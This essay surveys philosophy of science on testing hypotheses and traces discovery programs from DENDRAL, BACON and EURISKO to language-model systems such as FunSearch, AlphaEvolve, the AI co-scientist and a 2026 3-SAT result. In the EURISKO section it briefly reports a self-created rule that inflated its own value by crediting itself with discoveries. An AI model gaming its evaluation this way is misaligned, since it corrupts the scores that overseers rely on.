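Popper knew that defenders of a theory can always find something else to blame, and said that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He therefore proposed that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system easier to refute, or at least no harder. His example of an unacceptable hypothesis was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink as they move through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. According to Popper, the proposal had no testable consequences of its own and merely removed a conflict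 with experiment.

Both Neptune and Vulcan satisfy Popper's rule, since each gave astronomers a new object to look for. The rule would have stopped people from defending Vulcan by claiming it was ever harder to see, but Le Verrier couldn't have used it in 1859 to learn that he was blaming the wrong assumption. Popper also thought scientists should not give in at the first failure, because they might then never find out that they had been "very nearly right".

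Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, proposed judging a whole series of theories instead of a single one. In his terms, a research programme has a "hard core" that its supporters don't give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they may change. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating otherwise. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, quotes Lakatos's warning that in extreme cases researchers end up solving only problems they created themselves.

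By this standard, adding Neptune was progressive and adding Vulcan wasn't, but that was clear only after the searches. Lakatos gave no deadline by which a programme has to succeed, so his standard is better for judging a programme's history than for deciding what to do next.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks scientists can often find out which assumption is wrong by testing the assumptions separately. The central idea of her *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) is the severe test, which a hypothesis passes if it agrees with the result and would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose that photographs of an eclipse have an 80% chance of showing a planet near the Sun if there is one. If three independent sets show nothing, the hypothesis that there is no such planet has passed a severe test, because the chance of missing a real planet three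 times is only 0.8%.

Mayo applies this approach to the 1919 eclipse that impressed Popper. Einstein's theory implied that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and a calculation based on Newton gave half of that. One of the telescopes in Brazil measured about 0.9 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers set that result aside and blamed the Sun's heat for distorting a mirror. This looks like the kind of excuse Popper warned against, but Mayo argues that they had evidence of the fault that didn't depend on believing Einstein. The star images were blurred, and a distorted mirror would have made the measurements unreliable whichever theory they favoured.

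This is the most practical answer to Duhem where people can carry out such tests, but it works best for errors that somebody has already thought of. It also requires tests that do little harm when they fail, which alignment research can't always provide.

### Sharing the blame by Bayes' rule

Gershman uses a formula from Strevens to divide the blame. Let h be the main theory and a the auxiliary hypothesis. Assume that the observation d is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then

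P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] ÷ [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's law a probability of 0.95 and thinks that, if the law is right, there is a 0.5 probability that no unknown body affects the orbit. The probability that both are true is 0.475. An irregular orbit rules out this combination and leaves 0.525, of which 0.475 belongs to Newton's law plus an unknown body. The law's probability therefore falls only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.475 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.90, so looking for a new planet is a sensible response.

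If searches for an unknown body fail, it becomes more probable that there is none, and the same irregularity counts more strongly against Newton's law. The last column shows a more stubborn astronomer, who starts with a probability of 0.999 for the law.

| Probability of "no unknown body", if Newton is right | Newton's law, starting from 0.95 | Newton's law, starting from 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
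| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Gershman concludes that holding on to a theory after a failed prediction can be rational. On this account, Le Verrier's first response was reasonable both times, and Vulcan should have lost support as the searches failed. But the formula assumes that every alternative to "both are true" predicts the observation with certainty. That assumption doesn't suit Mercury well, because neither an unspecified planet nor "some other law of gravity" implies exactly 43 arcseconds. Gershman defends it as a description of how people think, citing experiments in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

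The stubborn astronomer raises a further problem, because both astronomers follow the same rule and see the same evidence, but only one ends up doubting Newton. Mayo objects to letting prior opinions decide what gets blamed. According to Hartmann, she called an earlier Bayesian solution by the philosopher Jon Dorling "Dorling's Homework Problem". The formula is useful for working out what someone's assumptions imply, but when people have different assumptions, separate tests of the mirror or the sky are a better way to settle the argument.

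### Using Bayes' rule without trusting the list

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, combine Bayesian calculation with Popper's attitude to theories. They use Bayes' rule to estimate quantities within a model, but they don't treat the result as the probability that the model is true. They expect the model to be false in some respect, so they look for ways it fails and then change it. One method is to simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data.

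Suppose a statistician tosses a coin twenty times and gets ten heads followed by ten tails. Her model has three hypotheses with equal priors: the chance of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. All three treat the tosses as independent. Bayes' rule gives a fair coin a probability of about 74%, which looks reasonable. She then draws one of the three values according to its posterior probability, simulates twenty tosses with it, counts the switches between heads and tails, and repeats this many times. The real sequence switches only once, and only about one simulated sequence in 1,800 switches that rarely.

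The check shows that all three hypotheses fit the data poorly, which the posteriors don't show. The long runs also suggest that each toss depends on the one before, so the statistician has a reason to add hypotheses of that kind and start again. But the statistician had to think of counting switches. A check on the number of heads would have found nothing wrong, because ten out of twenty is typical of a fair coin.

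## Where did the hypotheses of discovery programs come from?

In the coin example, the statistician could use Bayes' rule only to choose among three hypotheses, and she had to think of a better kind herself. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to write programs that generate new hypotheses as well as choose among them. Any such program needs a vocabulary for stating hypotheses, a way of proposing them, and a test that separates good ones from bad. How much credit a program deserves for a discovery depends on which of these its designers supplied.

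### Listing every possibility

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started the DENDRAL project at Stanford in 1965. The program's task was to work out the structure of a molecule from its formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the charged fragments that form when an instrument breaks the molecule up.

For example, the rules of chemical bonding allow eight structures for the formula C4H11N, and Lederberg had devised a procedure that lists all the structures for a formula without repeating any. Only two of the eight should have their strongest peak at mass 30, which is the mass of a fragment with one carbon, one nitrogen and four hydrogens. If the real spectrum had its strongest peak there, the program could predict a spectrum for each of the two, using rules about how molecules break, and rank them by how well the predictions matched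 the real one. With 20 carbon atoms instead of four, the same family has 14,715,813 structures, so the program used clues like the peak at 30 to restrict the list before generating it.

Chemists supplied DENDRAL with the vocabulary of atoms and bonds and the rules for how molecules break. Lederberg's procedure generated the candidate structures, and the program tested them by comparing their predicted spectra with the measured one. Of all the programs described here, DENDRAL comes closest to the Bayesian account, although it ranked structures without calculating probabilities. The formula and the bonding rules fixed every hypothesis it could consider, and evidence only removed or reordered them. This suited the problem because chemists had good reason to think the list was complete, so van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot hardly arises. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, searched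 the spectra of known molecules for new rules about how they break, but it still expressed those rules in the vocabulary chemists had supplied. In 1976 the team published the program's rules for three related families of steroids in a chemistry journal.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues developed BACON in the late 1970s and 1980s, partly to support Simon's claim that finding a pattern in data can be a rational process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs of this type as searching a "problem space", which has a starting state, a goal and operators that lead from one state to another. BACON starts with columns of measurements, its operators combine two columns into a new one, and its goal is a column in which every value is the same, within some tolerance for error. Its main rules are simple:

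- If a column is constant, propose that as a law.
- If two columns rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one column rises while the other falls, multiply them.

In the table, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
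| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides them and gets D/P. This column falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D, which gives D²/P. That column rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those two:

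(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

The result is constant, which is Kepler's third law. The constant is 1 only because Earth's value is 1 in both starting columns. With other units, the same steps would give a different constant.

BACON needed only three new columns, because each failed one showed which combination to try next.

Like Ullman and colleagues' learner, BACON builds hypotheses out of parts. But its proposals depend on the data, whereas the learner's are random, so BACON's are directed in Kronfeldner's sense. The abductive account fits BACON less well, because the program doesn't start from anything surprising and the law it finds doesn't explain why distant planets take longer to orbit. Kepler wanted such an explanation and thought that a power coming from the Sun provided it.

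### Had people already done the hard part?

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that BACON can't determine which data are relevant, which columns of data to relate, or what form of law to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point that the problem spaces of real science are often ill defined, and that somebody has to define one before rules of thumb can help.

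Kepler's history strongly supports the objection. Someone would treat distance from the Sun as a basic fact about a planet only if they accepted Copernicus's view that planets go round the Sun. Even then, the form of the law wasn't obvious. In 1596, more than twenty years before he found the third law, Kepler tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. BACON's designers knew that the answer was a formula relating distance and period, and they gave the program data on those two quantities and operators that could produce the formula.

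The usual reply is that scientists also inherit most of their vocabulary. Kepler took the arrangement of the planets from Copernicus and his best measurements from Tycho Brahe, but he still gets credit for the third law. There is also good evidence that BACON does something people find hard. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using search methods similar to BACON's. But if four of the 14 could find the law once they had the right two columns of numbers, much of Kepler's achievement must have been in getting to those columns.

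A later version, BACON.4, could add some columns of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives the electric current through three unlabelled wires. One battery drives currents of 2, 4 and 6 through them, and another drives 3, 6 and 9. The currents keep the same ratios whichever battery is used, so the program can give the wires the values 2, 4 and 6 and use these to predict the currents from other batteries. These values describe a property of the wires that nobody had measured, which physicists call conductance. The program can therefore go beyond the quantities in its data, but people still decided to combine batteries with wires and record the current.

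Kulkarni and Simon (1988) built KEKADA, a program that chooses experiments, to reproduce how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered how the liver makes urea. KEKADA sets an expectation for each experiment. When a result falls outside it, the program treats the result as a surprise, proposes possible causes and chooses experiments to tell them apart. Krebs, for example, was surprised to find that ornithine greatly increased urea production. KEKADA's procedure is close to Peirce's schema, and it addresses part of Gillies's objection because the program chooses which data to get next. But people typed in the results and had told KEKADA what kinds of cause there could be.

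### Looking for interesting concepts

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, started from about 115 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, rather than from measurements to explain. Lenat also gave it about 250 rules for creating new concepts and judging which were interesting. One rule was to look for inputs that give a function extreme results. When AM applied this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors, it found the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and those with exactly three, which are the squares of primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

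Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, traced much of this success to the programming language. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and varied them by editing the code. Its test for whether two lists were equal compared their first items and then applied the same test to the rest. Without the comparison of first items, the code tests only whether the lists are equally long, which is a step towards the concept of number. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small edits to short programs often produce something meaningful. In another language, most of them might have produced nonsense. Language also determined whether "green" was simpler than "grue", but here a good choice of language helped the search.

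Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also vary its own rules. He used it to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, testing the designs in simulated battles. EURISKO's fleets won in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the tournament rules, again in 1982. Lenat reviewed the designs between runs and estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

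Both programs fit Campbell's scheme of variation and selective retention, but only EURISKO's fleets faced anything like refutation. AM could check a conjecture against examples but couldn't prove it, and it kept concepts mostly because its rules rated them as interesting. A test is even weaker if the program can influence it. For example, one rule that EURISKO created earned a very high value by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries.

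### A robot scientist

In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that worked on the chemistry of baker's yeast, in *The Automation of Science*. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes, because the reactions they speed up take place in it, but didn't know which genes code for them. For each enzyme, Adam searched for genes that code for it in other organisms, looked for yeast genes with a similar sequence, and proposed that one of these codes for the enzyme in yeast.

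Adam then tested each proposal. If a gene does code for the proposed enzyme, yeast without that gene should grow differently when given certain nutrients. Adam picked the yeast strains, mixed the nutrients, measured growth and analysed the results. Technicians only had to supply materials and remove waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 for which there had been no earlier evidence. It counted a hypothesis as confirmed if a difference in growth as large as the one observed had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance. If all 20 hypotheses were false, about one would pass this test, so chance doesn't explain the result. King's team also checked some of the conclusions by hand. They found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as unexplained because its database was incomplete.

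Adam formed its hypotheses by abduction, using analogies with other organisms, and then ran tests that could refute them. It went further than BACON by producing its own data and finding things that nobody knew. But people had chosen both the form of every hypothesis, "this gene codes for that enzyme", and the model of yeast chemistry that showed where a gene was missing.

### When a language model makes the proposals

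People had to write out everything an early program might need to know. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) notes that this worked well for deduction, where a few premises are often enough. But proposing explanations draws on a huge amount of everyday and expert knowledge, and building a rule base for it took so much work that few projects got beyond toy problems. The paper gives the example "Sam is a dragon". A formal system given only the rule that dragons fly can conclude that Sam flies. An English reader would also infer that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune.

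A language model learns such associations from its training text, so its designers no longer have to list the possible hypotheses or write rules for combining their parts. People still do a lot, as the table shows for five systems or results.

| System or result | Vocabulary | Source of proposals | Test | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | Computer code | A language model rewriting one function | A program that calculates a score | Wrote the scoring program and the code around the function |
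| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Computer code | Several language models rewriting larger programs | Automatic scores | Chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs |
| AI co-scientist (2025) | Published science | Agents based on Google's Gemini models | Criticism by other agents, then experiments | Asked the question, supplied background and ran the experiments |
| Robin (2025) | Published science | Agents that read the literature | Laboratory experiments | Chose the disease and did the laboratory work |
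| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm (2026) | Published mathematics | A Claude model | A proof checker | Improved the presentation |

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's FunSearch to the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the most one can choose is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, too many to check every selection.

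For FunSearch, people wrote a program that goes through points in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch scored each function by the size of the set it produced, then prompted the model with some of the best functions to write a better one. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The functions were readable code, so the researchers could also study them. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in one of the functions, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and improved their results.

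AlphaEvolve applies the same method to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The models found the new method by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than fifty mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%.

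These two systems fit conjecture and refutation better than the earlier programs do, but imperfectly. Their guesses are far from blind, since a model trained on a lot of code is much more likely to propose a working function than a nonsensical one. The score also measures how good a candidate is without identifying what is wrong with it, so most of the progress comes from hill-climbing. Hill-climbing requires a score that is easy to calculate and measures what people actually want, and this requirement also matters for agents that do alignment research.

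### Was the co-scientist's hypothesis already in the literature?

Google's AI co-scientist works on questions that have no such score. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks them. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports that the system reproduced a discovery about bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had made but not yet published.

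The discovery concerns stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that contains DNA and a tail that attaches to a host. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but has to take tails from phages. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. The Imperial team, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. The team gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background, and two days later it ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

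News reports contrasted these two days with the roughly ten years of human research, which is misleading because most of those years went into finding the puzzle and doing the experiments. *New Scientist* raised a more serious challenge. It pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread, and that this paper was among the background material. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

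The 2023 paper didn't contain the whole answer, though. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species. *New Scientist* suggested that the co-scientist may have got the right answer because it missed this supposed limit, which had held the researchers back.

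I think both sides are partly right. The hypothesis wasn't in print, so the system didn't merely retrieve it. But it was a short step from a paper in the prompt, and the people who wrote the prompt already knew which question had an interesting answer. One could measure how short the step was by giving the same page to biologists who hadn't heard of the result and counting how many reached the same explanation. Background material matters in other cases too, as in the work on biomedical hypotheses that He and Chen describe, where adding more examples to the prompt made a model's proposals more often correct but less novel.

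The abductive account fits the co-scientist best. The system starts from a puzzling fact, proposes explanations and ranks them, and its success here was probably a modest case of creative abduction. If the magazine's explanation is correct, background knowledge misled the people but not the program, as it misled the physicists who resisted Einstein's particles of light. But ignoring a limitation is often a mistake, so one success isn't enough to recommend it as a method. The co-scientist also proposed drugs for liver fibrosis, but the biologist Steven O'Reilly objected that they were already well known to act against it.

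Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines proposals from the literature with repeated experiments. Its first project was on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, its agents proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested a selection in the laboratory, and one worked, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin analysed the data and proposed an experiment to find out how the drug acts, then a second round of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan were already using for glaucoma.

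Robin's first proposals were abductive, and its second round of proposals depended on which of the first had survived a test. The experiments could have refuted the claim that ripasudil affects cells in a dish, but only trials with patients could show whether it prevents blindness.

### An idea that a machine could check

In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one switch is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

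Trying all settings takes up to 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a faster algorithm from 1985 that takes roughly 1.618^n steps, or about 2^(0.69n). The hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit: for some number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

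Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the bound that OpenAI's model achieved. Leaving out a constant and a less important factor, the exponent is

n × (log log n) ÷ √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to one, it is 1 when n is 2^16, 0.75 when n is 2^64, and still 0.5 when n is 2^256. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses (switches or rules). No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the discovery is purely theoretical.

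According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). The algorithm can also count how many settings satisfy the rules, which is a harder problem. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The materials came from existing mathematics. Cook lists the ingredients of Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, and one of them is sparsification, a way of replacing a puzzle with others that have relatively few rules. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, had developed this tool with Francis Zane. The 92 references in Anthropic's paper include work on satisfiability and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The references suggest that the new part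 was a combination of known methods, some from distant fields, though they don't show how the model reached its idea. Such a combination agrees with Peirce's remark that reasoning can rearrange things a person has perceived separately.

Conjecture and refutation seems to fit this kind of search best, although Anthropic's short statement about the 3-SAT result doesn't list failed attempts. Anthropic does report failures from another project, in which a research version of Claude worked on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. It says that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks, and found a new lower bound.

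The Bayesian account has particular trouble with mathematics. An ideal Bayesian gives every logical truth a probability of one, so it would have been certain since 1999 that the hypothesis was false. The account leaves out that real reasoners have to discover logical facts too. Garber's proposal about old evidence allows for this by treating what a theory implies as something one can learn.

Popper's account also needs adjusting here, because a scientific theory remains a conjecture however many tests it passes, whereas a proof settles a mathematical question. Both companies' results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer checks the proof of a formal statement, so somebody also has to check that the statement is the intended one. Szeider confirmed this for OpenAI's version, whose bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper but still refutes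 the hypothesis. For Anthropic's version, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

Checking the proof and understanding it were separate tasks. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo called the first version he received from OpenAI completely unreadable. Ryan O'Donnell and Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, while ChatGPT helped them explore definitions and possible proofs.

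In 2022, Fortnow dreamed of an AI system that could fill in the details of his proofs and verify them. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still believes that settling P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

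The fate of the hypothesis also bears on how much a failed search can prove. One reason to believe the hypothesis was that able people had looked for a much faster algorithm for 27 years and found none. As with Mercury's orbit, nobody could estimate how likely they had been to find one. Other researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that further problems are hard, such as finding large groups of people in a network who all know each other. Fortnow points out that those conclusions may still be true, but the argument for them no longer holds.

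## Are the research ideas of language models new, and do they work?

The 3-SAT algorithm was new, and a proof checker confirmed that it works. But it is one result, and people heard about it because it succeeded. To learn what language models' ideas are usually like, researchers have to collect many, including bad ones, and compare them with people's ideas. Most research ideas come without a proof or a score, so somebody also has to judge them.

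### Reviewers found a model's ideas more novel

In the first large comparison of human and model research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language technology researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. The researchers had ten days and chose from seven topics, such as safety and factual accuracy. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote a proposal on the same topic for each human one.

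The program retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It then removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, with the model comparing ideas in pairs. All the proposals, human and machine, were rewritten in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

The reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference held up whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas also scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but chance could easily explain both of these differences.

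The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on before. The model's entries, by contrast, had won a tournament, though only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, which limited the competition.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them in half and checked how well one half's scores predicted which ideas the other half put in the top or bottom quarter. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best language model they tried as a judge reached 53.3%.

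### What happened when people tried the ideas

Those reviewers judged whether ideas looked worth pursuing. To see how the ideas turned out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) and randomly assigned each one an idea from their chosen topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 a model's. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or a model had thought of the idea.

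| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas lost significantly more on all four scores. Reviewers who read the ideas before the experiments often praised them on the condition that they worked, while later reviewers could see the results. One of the model's methods, for example, did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and a need for a lot of computing power, which the earlier reviewers had overlooked.

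One change may have put the model's ideas at a disadvantage. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

The drop is good evidence that a proposal can look better than it is, and that this happened more with the model's proposals than with people's. It is weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. Their final scores were higher on every measure, but none of those differences is statistically significant when each idea is counted once.

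Some of the drop may also be luck. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, a little below the full human average of 5.10. If we start from the full averages, the model ideas' effectiveness score falls by roughly one point more than the human ideas' score, instead of 1.8 points more.

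The fall in novelty is odd, because the methods hadn't changed. Stricter reviewers alone can't explain it, since the human ideas kept their score. Perhaps the model's ideas sounded newer than they were in the proposals, and the finished papers made this easier to see. Both studies covered only prompting methods and a model that is now two and a half years old, so they are better evidence of the risks of judging ideas from proposals alone than of what current models can do.

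### Models like to combine things

A set of ideas can be narrow even when each one looks reasonable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) tested for this using 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea. The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from 2026 but behind today's leading models.

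Chen and colleagues gave every idea two labels, one for the reason for doing the work and one for the kind of method, each chosen from a list of seven. The reasons include a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, and separate lines of research that nobody has connected. The methods include combining existing approaches (synthesis), proving something formally, and building a tool. Suppose the earlier papers are about detecting false statements by language models and about making models smaller. A plan to merge the two techniques would be labelled as connecting separate lines of research, with synthesis as its method. The reason for a plan to find out why the detector fails on long texts would be a missing explanation.

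GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels, after its labels for 150 papers closely matched those of two of the researchers. It labelled 12.1% of the human ideas as bridges, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of each of the nine models' ideas. It labelled synthesis as the method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of each model's.

For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also switched on "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column shows how far each mix of reasons is from the human mix:

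distance = ½ × the sum, over the seven reasons, of |model's share − human share|

This is the fraction of a model's ideas that would need a different label for the two mixes to match.

| Source | Bridges | Synthesis | Distance from human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 12.1% | 5.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 71.1% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% | 0.40 |
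| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 59.1% | 30.7% | 0.47 |

In every row, the distance is almost equal to the model's share of bridges minus the human share, so these two models differ from people on this measure almost entirely because they propose more bridges. Thinking longer made them propose even more, and giving them summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't help.

Poor writing doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in only 2.35% of the human ones. The human ideas were about ten times as likely to have "replace" as the main verb. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than either model's resembled the human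 idea, which could become a problem if many agents choose projects at once. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) proposes a protocol that agents working on AI safety can use to avoid one another's projects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. The human ideas come from published papers, so they had survived months of work and usually peer review, while each model had one attempt. People who had to suggest an idea quickly after reading six abstracts might also propose combining them. Giving researchers this task and labelling their answers in the same way would show how much of the gap is due to differences between people and models, and how much is due to comparing first thoughts with finished work.

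### Several explanations for the same facts

The labels describe the type of an idea, but two ideas of different types can predict the same things. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares hypotheses by their predictions instead. In its puzzles, a model sees one to four examples of an input and its output, and proposes a rule, written as a program, that turns each input into its output. The model then has to keep proposing different rules. *GEAR* uses Peirce's idea of abduction rather than inference to the best explanation because standard tests accept only one "best" answer, even when others fit the examples equally well.

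GEAR scores a set of rules on three things:

- **Consistency:** whether each rule reproduces all the examples.
- **Generalizability:** the share of new inputs for which a rule makes a definite prediction. This follows Popper's preference for theories that people can test in more ways.
- **Diversity:** how much the rules disagree about new inputs.

Suppose the examples are 1 → 1, 10 → 1 and 100 → 1. A list of these three pairs fits the examples but predicts nothing else. "Always answer 1" and "reverse the digits" also fit, but for 25 the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 52, so testing 25 would eliminate at least one of them. "Divide the number by itself" adds almost no diversity, because it agrees with "always answer 1" everywhere except at zero.

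One of GEAR's two measures of diversity is the average number of different predictions per input. Suppose one rule gives 1, 2, 3 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and another gives 1, 2, 2. There is one prediction for each of the first two inputs and two for the third, so the average is 4/3. For two rules, the average ranges from 1 if they always agree to 2 if they never do.

He et al. gave 1,500 problems to nine models from 2024 and 2025. The models proposed 50,340 rules, and 17,835 of them (35%) were consistent with the examples. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini did best. Among the open models, larger ones didn't reliably propose more diverse rules.

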